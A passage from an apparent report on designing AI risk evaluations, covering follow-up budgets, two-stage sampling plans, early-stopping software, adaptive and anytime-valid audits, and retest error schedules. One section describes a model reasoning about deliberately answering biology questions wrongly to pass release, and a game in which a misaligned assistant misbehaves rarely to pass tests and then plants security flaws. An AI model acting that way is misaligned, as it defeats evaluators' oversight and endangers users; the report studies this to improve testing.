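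Choosing follow-ups by value per day can give a lower total value when only a few fit. With ten days, an evaluator using this method would choose D and then A, for 11.6 units, while C alone would be worth 12.0. When the list is short, the evaluator should compare the total value of whole combinations.

The ranking changes completely if the developer releases every system unless a follow-up confirms a flaw. The follow-up then prevents the whole expected loss from release, so its value is the chance of a flaw times the harm. A follow-up on B is worth 235 and one on C is worth 12. Weighting by harm is therefore the right rule when the developer ignores unconfirmed flags, at least if follow-ups cost about the same.

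Evaluators should count more than the days and tokens a follow-up uses. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) also includes burdens on the developer, such as giving access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting its deployment. If two follow-ups are about equally informative, the evaluator needs only the less burdensome one. According to the paper, no single number captures how informative an evaluation is, which is a fair objection to the table's last column. The losses in the table are also guesses in any real case, so it helps to check whether the order stays the same when they are doubled or halved.

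A prior probability is another unreliable input, especially for a new kind of system. The A-value, or abstention value, doesn't require one. It is the break-even cost that Epanomeritakis and Viviano used for the cash-transfer programmes. After a first study, a decision maker can adopt a policy, reject it, or abstain and pay for a second study. The decision maker uses the rule with the smallest worst-case total, across all possible true effects, of expected loss from a wrong decision plus the cost of the second study. As the second study gets more expensive, a narrower range of first results justifies it under this rule. The A-value is the cost at which the observed result no longer justifies a second study.

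Calculating an A-value requires only the estimated effect and its standard error. The A-value is high when the estimate is close to the point where the decision would change and the remaining uncertainty is large in terms of welfare. To spend a fixed budget, the funder ranks the follow-up studies by A-value divided by cost and funds them from the top until the next study doesn't fit. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that, when there are many candidates, this method comes close to the best possible worst-case result.

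Ranking results by statistical significance alone gives a different order from ranking them by A-value. The first study of a programme in Bangladesh had a p-value of 0.28, while the first study of one in Kenya was less conclusive, at 0.38. But the Bangladeshi estimate was about ten times less precise, which left room for a much larger mistake, and its A-value was equivalent to about $198,000, compared with $30,000 for the Kenyan programme. Choosing the least precise estimates doesn't work either. A programme in Rwanda had an even larger standard error, but its result was clear, so a follow-up was worth only about $1,300.

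Ranking by A-value differs most from a method that uses all 42 programmes to estimate a prior. A very imprecise study in Nepal ranks first by A-value and near the bottom by the other method. If Nepal's programme is like the rest, its own estimate hardly matters, and a second study just as imprecise wouldn't change the decision. If it may be quite different, the loss from a wrong decision could be very large. In simulations based on the 42 estimates, ranking by A-value did best or about equally well at most budgets. But the simulations treated the original estimates as the true effects, which disadvantages a method that pulls estimates towards the average.

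An AI evaluator with a good record of similar systems can use the value of information with a prior. For a new kind of system, the A-value is attractive, but its basic version works better for results that flag a problem than for clean results. If a system has no failures in n trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which makes the A-value zero too. An evaluator who applied it mechanically would therefore never follow up a clean result, however severe the possible harm. The basic version also assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve and that a given loss counts the same whichever mistake caused it. Epanomeritakis and Viviano describe extensions that relax both assumptions, but their applications are to economic programmes and medicine.

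## Should the split be fixed in advance or change as results arrive?

In the 100-day example, testing systems one at a time and following up each flag immediately resolved 0.38 more flags on average than the best fixed split. Running 23 first tests and then deciding how to use the rest of the budget achieved about four-fifths of that gain with a single decision point.

Factory inspectors and cancer researchers have used plans with one decision point for decades. AI evaluators can now adjust their plans more often, using software that decides after each trial or batch where to test next and whether to stop. This can save a lot of computing, but it can also make the results misleading, because tests chosen using earlier results are not a fair sample.

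### Plans with two fixed stages

In double sampling, an inspector checks a sample from a batch of goods, accepts the batch if the sample has few defects and rejects it if there are many. The inspector draws a second sample only if the first result falls in between. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains plans of this kind that had helped the Bell telephone companies cut their inspection costs.

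The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) uses the results of a first check to decide whether to do a second. The inspector checks 34 items from a batch of 401 to 10,000. The batch passes if there are no defects and fails if there are four or more. If there are one, two or three, the inspector checks another 34 items and passes the batch if the two samples have no more than three defects in total. The plan should reject at least 90% of batches in which a tenth of the items are defective.

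A single sample of 66 items, with the same limit of three defects, would lead to almost the same decisions. The double plan needs an average of 44 checks on a batch with 1% defects and 52 on a batch with 10%, saving a third of the work in the first case and a fifth in the second. In the worst case, it takes only two more checks than the single sample. It saves work because it uses the second sample only when the first is not enough to decide.

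Simon's *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989) applied a similar idea to early studies of cancer drugs, which test whether a drug shrinks enough patients' tumours to deserve further development. In one of his designs, a response rate of 10% is too low to justify pursuing a drug and a rate of 30% is high enough. The researchers first treat ten patients. If no more than one responds, they drop the drug. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and drop the drug if no more than five of all 29 respond.

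If the true response rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten patients responds and a 39% chance that exactly one does. The study therefore stops early 74% of the time, and the expected number of patients is

10 + 0.26 × 19 = 15.0,

about half the maximum. Such a drug gets through both stages only 4.7% of the time, while a drug with a 30% response rate gets through 80.5% of the time. Of the 19.5% of good drugs that the design rejects, about three-quarters fail at the first stage, so ten patients is a rather small number on which to give up.

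Simon found this design by searching through the possible combinations for the one with the fewest patients on average when the drug is poor. He also published "minimax" designs, which have the smallest possible maximum. For the same rates and error limits, the two compare as follows:

| Design | First stage | Stop after first stage if responses are at most | Maximum size | Average size at a 10% rate | Average size at a 30% rate |
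|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 | 1 | 29 | 15.0 | 26.2 |
| Minimax | 15 | 1 | 25 | 19.5 | 24.6 |

Simon preferred the minimax design when patients arrive slowly. In another of his examples, it raises the average number of patients only from 19.8 to 20.4 but cuts the maximum from 35 to 25, which could shorten the trial by a year if a hospital recruits ten patients a year. An AI evaluator with four days of access should similarly care more about the maximum than the average. Simon also warned that a very small first stage can mislead when patients differ widely, since the first few may be unusual. A first stage of ten AI tasks can mislead in the same way if those tasks happen to be easy.

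To use the design on an AI system, an evaluator would count failures instead of responses. A system with at most one failure in ten trials would get no more tests, and a system with two or more would get 19 more. The design distinguishes a failure rate of 10% from one of 30%, but both rates are far too high for dangerous behaviour. Distinguishing 1% from 3% would take roughly ten times as many trials at each stage.

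The threshold for continuing matters a great deal. The most common design before Simon's started with 14 patients and continued if even one responded. A drug with a response rate of only 5% has a 51% chance of continuing under that rule. Similarly, if most systems have low failure rates, an evaluator who follows up every system that fails at least once in 14 trials would spend half or more of the second-stage capacity on those systems.

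Simon stopped at two stages because a patient's response can take weeks or months to judge and doctors dislike repeated pauses in recruitment. He noted that two stages often achieve much of the saving of a plan that decides after every patient. AI evaluators face similar delays when experts grade the results by hand. A later design, in *Adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* (2006), also has two stages, but the size of the second depends on the result of the first. That would suit an evaluator who sees one system fail twice in ten trials and another fail eight times, since the first system needs much more testing before the evaluator can reach a conclusion.

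### Using a pilot to place the remaining tests

If the aim is to estimate an overall failure rate, the evaluator can use a pilot to decide where the remaining tests should go. The two-stage audit in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, with its pilot of ten outputs per group, does this by two-stage Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If x of the ten are failures, the method estimates the group's failure rate as

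r = (x + 0.5) / 11

and its standard deviation as √(r(1 − r)). Each group then gets further checks in proportion to its number of unchecked outputs times this standard deviation.

As an illustration, take three groups and a budget of 200 checks, of which the pilot uses 30:

| Group | Outputs | Pilot failures in 10 | Estimated standard deviation | Further checks | Further checks by group size alone |
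|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0 | 0.21 | 77 | 102 |
| B | 3,000 | 1 | 0.34 | 63 | 51 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 30 | 17 |

Adding half a failure to each pilot count ensures that group A, the largest group, gets further checks. All ten of A's pilot results were clean, so without this adjustment its estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would assign it no more checks.

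If the pilot results determine how many more outputs are checked, averaging all the checks in a group gives a biased estimate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the evaluator checks ten outputs in the pilot, then ten more if none failed or 40 more if any did. A pilot with no failures makes up half of the final sample, but one with failures makes up only a fifth, so the estimate is 9.0% on average instead of 10%. The paper's estimate removes this bias by counting the pilot failures only for the ten outputs checked and using only the second-stage results to estimate the rest of the group. In a group of thousands, the pilot then helps decide where to look but adds almost nothing else to the final estimate.

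Running a pilot to set the split may not be worth the trouble. In the paper's simulations with 200 checks on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, splitting the checks equally among groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to group size cut this to 2.46. An allocation that used the true standard deviations, which a real pilot could only estimate, lowered it only to 2.41. With groups as uneven in size as these, an evaluator can skip the pilot and lose very little. A pilot would be more useful if the groups were similar in size but a few varied much more than the others.

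### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

AISI's optstop software starts with a full testing plan and cuts it short wherever more trials would add little. It tracks uncertainty for each item, such as a prompt that the evaluator plans to run ten times, and for each grouping of items, usually one model on one task. A statistical model combines the results of all the items in a grouping.

At each level, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a given probability (97% by default). It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough (five percentage points wide in the tests described below). It can also stop when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking, even if it is still wide. If neither happens, testing continues to the end of the plan.

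Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score and low, medium and high performance. Almost every setting had 2,000 trials, made up of 200 items run ten times each. He always ran the full plan and compared its score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, with an average of 81%. On a scale from zero to one, the early scores differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 and at most by 0.022.

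These savings are partly due to a generous starting plan, since ten runs of one item give much less information than one run each of ten different items. AISI accepts that the savings would be smaller with leaner plans. The intervals are also less reliable than they look, since in a separate simulation, those that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

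For safety tests, a bigger worry is that a precise average can hide a rare failure. In the settings with continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, too few to run each of the 200 items once. An evaluator who wanted to know whether any item triggers dangerous behaviour would have had no results for the items left unrun.

optstop does have a safeguard for rare successes, which matter when the test measures a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the real interval has to be five times narrower. In a simplified case with independent trials and no successes, that raises the number of trials needed from about 70 to about 350. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials would then have a 30% chance of revealing it, up from 7%. The safeguard helps, but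 it would still miss such an ability more often than not. None of the nine settings triggered it, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%; Pilditch tested it separately.

### Sending trials where failures are likely

Besides cutting trials, an evaluator looking for failures can use the results so far to choose each new trial. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury do this with Thompson sampling, a rule from the 1930s for choosing among options with unknown success rates.

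The rule keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. Before each trial, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies each rate by that scenario's score for how serious a failure would be, and runs the scenario with the highest product. The result then narrows that scenario's range. The seriousness score is 5 for scenarios with irreversible actions, 3 or 4 for other changes to a customer's booking, and 1 for looking something up.

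Suppose an irreversible scenario has failed in one of three trials and a lookup has failed in all three. Their average draws are 0.4 and 0.8, which give products of 2.0 and 0.8. A second irreversible scenario that has never run has an average draw of 0.5 and a product of 2.5, so it will often go first. The first irreversible scenario will still get turns because the draws are random. The lookup will rarely run because its product can never exceed 1. The full version of the rule also estimates the failure rates of untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

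Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the rule on 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench. They replayed 824 recorded trials of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in the order each method would have chosen. Each failure a method found added its seriousness score to that method's total, and the table shows each total as a share of the highest possible. The simple rule multiplies the seriousness score by the failure rate so far and usually picks the highest result, but it picks at random a tenth of the time.

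| Trials | Uniform testing | Simple rule | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling found about 3.5 times as much as uniform testing. By 700 trials it found only 1.2 times as much, because few recorded failures were left to find. The simple rule did almost as well as Thompson sampling at 50 trials and slightly better at 100, so most of the benefit at small budgets comes from concentrating on serious scenarios that have already failed.

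That is also the main weakness of the result. The total counts every failure, including repeats of the same one. The highest possible total for 50 trials is 250, reached when every trial is a failure of an irreversible scenario, and a method can get close to it by repeatedly running a few bad scenarios. A second failure of the same scenario gives a safety evaluator useful confirmation, but a tenth adds very little. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

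GPT-4o also failed often. Their figures imply that a little over 40% of trials failed under uniform testing, so the rule had plenty of failures to use after a few trials. If a recent model fails a scenario once in 1,000 trials, 50 trials will probably produce no failures, leaving only the seriousness scores to guide the split. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario that gets few trials as verified safe.

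Evaluators should do further work before combining this method with optstop, which assumes that items arrive in random order. Pilditch cautions that choosing items adaptively may undermine optstop's stopping decisions.

### How early results distort later ones

Choosing tasks for follow-up by their failure rates makes the chosen ones look worse than they are. Suppose 50 tasks all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the evaluator runs each ten times. On average, the worst-looking task will fail 3.5 times, or 35%. If the evaluator then runs that task ten more times, it will fail once on average. The simplest remedy is to choose the task from the first results and report the failure rate from the follow-up alone.

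Checking the results repeatedly makes a false finding more likely. A standard statistical test might have a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a system exceeds a failure limit. If the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false finding is eventually certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

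Retesting until a system passes favours the developer. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. An honest developer can produce the same effect by making a series of small fixes and retesting after each one, if none of the fixes works.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when they stop testing. Zhou and colleagues build their test as a betting game. Suppose a system should pass at least 90% of trials, but the evaluator suspects the pass rate is nearer 70% on some kind of prompt. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

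If the true pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1,

so the evaluator can't expect to gain. In such a game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. When it does reach 20, the evaluator can conclude that the system falls short, with no more than a 5% risk of error. Three failures in a row at the start would be enough. If the system really does fail 30% of these prompts, it takes roughly 20 trials. The evaluator can choose each prompt in the light of everything so far, because the bets stay unprofitable as long as the system meets the standard on every kind of prompt chosen.

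The stake can shrink even when the system is flawed, because the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore run two tests side by side. The first tests the claim that the system meets the standard in every group of inputs above a certain size, and rejecting it means the system has a flaw. The second tests the claim that the evaluator's search method will find a failing group within a budget of m trials, and rejecting this claim means the system has passed this particular audit.

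The two tests differ in when they can finish. A flaw can show up at any point, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the mth trial, because until then its chance of correctly doing so is no higher than the error rate it allows. The evaluator starts betting on a pass only at the mth trial. In the 90% example, if it bets on a true pass rate of 97%, it needs about 40 passes in a row for the stake to reach 20.

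In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, searches that adapted to the results found planted weaknesses more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. When the location of a weakness was known in advance, 15 to 25 trials could prove it was there. In a test on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes, the adaptive search learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was weak. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category.

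The fixed plans often passed systems that had a planted flaw. These passes were statistically correct, because the plans hadn't been able to find the flaw, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the system was sound. In theory, a pass covers the whole system only if the search would eventually find any failing group. An evaluator who reports a pass should therefore describe the search method and ideally test it on a system with a known flaw.

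A sequential test can also run out of material before it reaches a conclusion. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) solve this by fixing the number of items in advance and specifying a fallback test in case the items run out. Within that limit, their method assigns each item to an AI, a human, or one and then the other for scoring. In their numerical examples, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of all-human and all-AI scoring. The saving was largest when the cost of human review was moderate.

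### Retests after a fix

A developer who has seen the failed prompts can fix the system for those prompts alone, so a retest needs new ones. Lonkar (2026) sets out rules for such retests in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, which deals with agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The developer freezes each new version before the evaluator draws its test items. If anyone uses the results to change the system, the changed version needs a new set of items. The method also divides one allowance for error among the successive versions, so that many attempts don't make a lucky pass likely. An automated judge needs its own check on each version, because an update may change the style of the answers in a way that affects the judge's results. The rules would also suit any developer's fixes, though Lonkar tested the statistics only in a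 simulation.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated three of the several ways to divide the allowance for error. The simulation covered 24 successive certifications of an AI system, with a 400-trial audit each time. Each version had a 70% chance of having a failure rate of 2%, which was acceptable. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly at the 5% limit, and it should not have passed.

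The first schedule halves the permitted error rate at each new test, so the total never exceeds 5%. The second allows a 5% error rate on every test. Under the third, alpha-investing, each test reduces the remaining error allowance, and each certification restores some of it.

| Schedule | Chance of at least one false certification in 24 tests | Share of acceptable versions certified | Approximate share of certifications that were false |
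|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Same allowance each time | 23.1% | 94% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92% | 2.7% |

Halving gives the strongest protection, but by about the 15th test it certified almost no acceptable versions, because 400 trials are too few to reach the certainty it requires. To keep certifying 94% of acceptable versions at the tenth test, the evaluator would need roughly 1,200 trials.

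deVadoss treats the choice between schedules as a policy judgment and doesn't recommend one, but suggests that regulators may care about the share of certifications that are false, which alpha-investing limits. In this simulation, though, using the same allowance each time did better than alpha-investing on all three measures. The advantage of alpha-investing is that its limit doesn't depend on how many versions are bad. If 90% of the versions were unacceptable instead of 30%, about a quarter of the certifications under the constant allowance would be false. An evaluator who expects mostly sound versions loses little by keeping the allowance constant. One who faces a developer submitting weak versions again and again needs a schedule with a guarantee.

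### What each approach needs from the reserve

Evaluators with short access windows should probably fix the size of each stage in advance and use results from the first only to decide how to run the second. In the 100-day example, full flexibility adds little to this approach, and it depends on quick results. With Thompson sampling, for instance, each choice depends on the previous result. If experts take a day to grade a batch of trials, an evaluator with four days of access can revise its plan only three times.

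A plan like Simon's needs a reserve of second-stage trials shared by all the systems. Suppose 100 systems each have a failure rate of 10%, and each gets ten first-stage trials, then 19 more if it continues. Reserving second-stage trials for every system would take 1,900 trials. On average only 26 systems continue, and a reserve of 646 trials, which covers 34 systems, is enough at least 95% of the time. If a shared flaw raised every system's failure rate to 30%, about 85 would continue, and the reserve would cover fewer than half of them.

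Two-stage Neyman allocation is designed to use the whole budget, so the evaluator has to set aside part of it for confirming flags before starting. The pilot also grows with the number of groups. With 15 groups and 200 checks, the pilot would use 150 checks and leave only 50 to allocate.

With optstop, the evaluator still has to budget for the full plan, because testing will run to the end if the estimate never settles. Any savings can go into the reserve only after they have been made, though the evaluator can roughly forecast them by running optstop on the results of earlier, similar tests. Thompson sampling has no separate first round, but the evaluator should keep some trials back to rerun the worst scenarios, since the failure rates that led to their selection are likely to be too high.

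For an anytime-valid audit, the evaluator should budget enough trials for the system to pass, because passing takes the most trials. If m is 100, a clean system in the 90% example needs about 140 trials, and more if it fails any of the last 40. A flawed system may need only 20, which leaves the other 120 for finding out what is wrong with it.

An evaluator planning retests needs to reserve unseen test material as well as trials. If it expects three rounds of fixes, it should prepare four separate sets of test items before the first test and show the developer only the sets it has already used. For cyber tests built on unpublished vulnerabilities, the material could easily cost more than running the tests.

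## When is it better to spend everything in the first round?

In the 100-day example, the evaluator did best with no reserve when the developer withheld every flagged system and a missed flaw was very harmful. Economists, statisticians and game theorists offer several other arguments for spending everything on first tests. Some support a smaller reserve, but others count against first tests as much as against follow-ups.

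### When a second stage makes selection worse

Adding a second test can lead to worse choices even if the second test is free and more accurate than the first. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives the example of a government that has enough preventive treatment for 5% of its population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk. People's risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test measures each person's risk with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The government can treat the 5% with the highest scores, or it can give the top 10% a second test, with an error of at most 0.2, and treat the half who score highest on that.

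On these assumptions, the average risk of the people treated is 0.925 with one test and 0.922 with two. (Perfect information would give 0.975.) To end up with 5% after two cuts, the government has to use a lower threshold at the first cut, which admits people with lower risks. The people who remain have similar risks, so the second test's errors are large compared with the real differences between them.

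Lagziel and Lehrer prove that, for any spread of values and errors within bounded ranges, one stage beats two when the quota is small enough. This holds however accurate the second test is, provided that each test does more than a tiny share of the sorting. With a large enough quota, two stages are better. In the treatment example, this happens when there is treatment for more than 70% of people. Adding many more stages brings the selection close to perfect at any quota.

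AI audits rarely meet two of the theorem's conditions. One is the fixed quota, since a developer can usually withhold four systems or none, depending on what the evaluator finds. The other is that the second stage uses only the new score. An evaluator who keeps both scores could still choose by the first alone, so making the best use of both can't be worse on average than doing that.

The theorem applies to a team that can escalate only a few cases and regrades its shortlist without looking at the first scores. The team should still report the failure rate from the follow-up alone, but use the results of both rounds to decide which systems to act on.

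### Depth costs coverage

Yang and colleagues measured what deeper testing costs in DepthBenchCAD. Their subject is computer-aided-design programs and not safety. A language model writes a program that draws a part such as a bracket, and the test then edits the dimensions to see whether the design still works. The evaluator can spend the budget on more design tasks, more programs per task or more edits per program. With q tasks, g programs per task and k of the M possible edits per program, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

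σ_T²/q + σ_G²/(qg) + (1/k − 1/M) × σ_E²/(qg),

where σ_T² is the variance between tasks, σ_G² the variance between programs for the same task, and σ_E² the variance between edits of the same program. More edits shrink only the last term, while more tasks shrink all three.

In the main experiment, the budget equaled the cost of 1,024 edits, and each task had 16 possible edits. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated failure rate, in percentage points.

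| Model that wrote the programs | Cost of one program, in edits | Error with 4 edits | Error with 8 edits | Error with 16 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The best number of edits differed between models. For GPT-4.1 mini, going from four edits to 16 reduced the number of programs in the test from 184 to 48 and raised the mean squared error by 69%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose programs cost more to generate, the same change reduced the number of programs only from 46 to 30 and lowered the mean squared error by 58%.

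With one program per task, the best depth is roughly

k = √((σ_E² / H) × (cost of a new task and program / cost of one edit)),

where H is σ_T² + σ_G² − σ_E²/M. If σ_E² is four times H and a new task and program cost as much as 18 edits, the best depth is √72, or between eight and nine edits. An evaluator should therefore go deeper when starting a new test is expensive and results vary a lot within each one. Yang and colleagues used pilot data to predict whether more edits would help and were right in 19 of 20 comparisons. But on average, the plans they fitted to each model did slightly worse in the main experiment than simply making all 16 edits every time.

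If the evaluator only wants an average, reacting to early results may add little. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers how to divide a fixed budget between different tasks and repeated runs. When repeated runs of a task always give the same outcome, the paper's method narrows confidence intervals at the fastest rate possible in the worst case, even compared with methods that choose each run based on earlier results. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

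Finding individual failures is a different task, and Yang and colleagues exclude both worst-case risk and the certification of single programs from their study. Suppose that one program in ten fails on exactly one of its 16 edits. Both shallow plans test four edits per program, so on average three quarters of the flawed programs they test would get a clean result. At the costs in the table, the shallow plan for GPT-4.1 mini would find an average of 4.6 flawed programs and the deep plan 4.8. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shallow plan would find 1.2 and the deep plan 3.0.

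*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found the same pattern in safety tests on AIRBench. Broad, shallow testing gave every model a strong safety score but missed some failures. For several models, most prompts produced no failures. An evaluator can reasonably spend the whole budget on breadth to compare models' average safety, but needs to save some for follow-up tests when looking for a dangerous failure.

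### Findings that nobody acts on

Holding money back for follow-up tests also makes less sense when repairs are slow. The company in *Reliability of AI Agents* uses an AI agent to conduct job interviews by video, and it changed its production system only three times in five months. The estimated share of interviews with a critical failure rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, but the next production change didn't come until mid-July.

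In a simple example from the paper, an evaluator should hold back more of its budget, not less, when the developer can make few repairs. A system has two suspected flaws, but only one is real, and the developer doesn't know which. The real flaw costs 10 units and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the developer can make | Expected gain without a test | Expected gain with a test | Value of the test |
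|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A follow-up test is most valuable when the developer can make exactly one repair, because it keeps the developer from wasting that repair. It is worthless only when the developer can repair nothing, and in that case a first test is also worthless unless someone can use it to stop the release. Before reducing the reserve for follow-up tests, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer has limited capacity for repairs before the next decision or none.

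Delay is a better reason to keep the reserve small. The interview agent's reliability changed even between logged updates. After about five weeks without new ratings (the estimate ranges from one to 21), uncertainty about its reliability would have grown as large as the biggest change seen around any production update. Despite that wide range, if an evaluator must wait two months to follow up a flag on a changing system, a fresh test would probably be more useful than trying to confirm the old result.

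Testing before release gives the developer more chance to act. On a pre-release version of the interview agent, the average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten, and the problem never reached production. The company's records don't show whether the ratings were the reason.

### Reserves that expire

An evaluator can lose access to a model, or the developer can release it, before the evaluator has spent the budget reserved for follow-up tests. The importance of this risk depends on how much the first tests are worth without follow-ups. If unconfirmed flags have no value, a risk of losing the whole reserve lowers the value of every plan by the same proportion, so the best split stays the same.

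The best split does change if the developer blocks every system with an unconfirmed flag, because first tests then prevent harm by themselves. Under that rule, with the 100-day budget and a missed flaw three times as bad as a wrongly blocked system, the best reserve for follow-up tests is 25 days as long as the chance of losing it is below about 12%. The best reserve falls to 15 days above that, to ten days above 35%, and to zero above 57%.

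Days reserved for follow-up tests can be useless if the scope of the investigation is fixed in advance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Under terms like these, spare days are of little use for investigating a surprise outside the seven questions.

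After a release, evaluators can usually test the public version without a deadline. But Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, doubt that this leads to quick revisions of risk estimates, because testers also have to prepare for the next model and companies continue to compete. Their argument seems plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements.

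The risk that access to the model will expire is often a reason to start follow-up tests sooner rather than to reserve less of the budget for them. On the first day, an evaluator can run the tests most likely to raise flags, then investigate each flag as it appears. The evaluator can also save full transcripts and reserve some expert hours for reading them, which doesn't require access to the model.

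### Models that recognise a test

More tests of any kind may add nothing if the model can tell that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives an early example from Claude 3.7. In its written reasoning, the model planned to answer some biology questions wrongly because a high score would have prevented its release. It then concluded that this was probably a test of ethics and answered correctly.

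They use a simple game to study how much testing can reveal about such models. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it never misbehaves. Once released, the assistant does 10,000 real tasks and could plant a security flaw in any of them. If a misaligned assistant (one whose goals conflict with the company's) misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1%, its chance of passing would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

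A strategic assistant would choose its rate of misbehaviour, p, with the tests in mind. Suppose that it can't distinguish tests from real tasks and gains only from planting flaws. It then maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p,

the chance of passing times the rate of misbehaviour afterwards. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant passes 37% of the time and then plants about ten flaws. With 2,000 tests it would still pass 37% of the time, but would plant only about five. In this game, extra tests don't catch more misaligned models, but they do limit the damage from those that pass.

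If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all of them, so the number of tests makes no difference. If it can only sometimes recognise one, the value of more tests depends on where the clues are. When real tasks often contain clues that no test could include, the assistant can behave well until it sees one, so more tests don't help. When the clues are mostly in the tests, a task without any is probably real, so the assistant misbehaves on it. The evaluator can then catch it with tests that contain no clues.

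Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking results from such simple models too literally. The numbers also depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. If the assistant gained even a thousandth as much from behaving well as from planting a flaw, its best choice would be never to misbehave. But the general point holds for both rounds. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognises the tests gains little by moving money from follow-ups to more first tests of the same kind. It would do better to pay for more realistic tests, or to keep a reserve for checking clean results in a setting without the suspected clues. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that completes a cyberattack has shown that it can, whatever it does in other tests.

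### Buying access instead of tests

The evaluator may also have a better use for its money or bargaining power than tests in either round. Goyal and colleagues compared access to a model's internal workings, data (the number of queries) and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the three resources together.

The first audit task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, the network had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used small classifiers built for the study. The third was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the two detection tasks, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

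| Audit task | More access | More queries | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger networks | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if there is access | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then barely | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with one or more | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

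When the auditor saw only the classifier's final predictions, it detected manipulated answers no better than chance, however many queries it made, so neither saving queries for later nor making more in the first round would have helped. In lie detection, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. An auditor with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Mistral was the exception among the four models, since more transcripts could make up for the lack of access to its layers.

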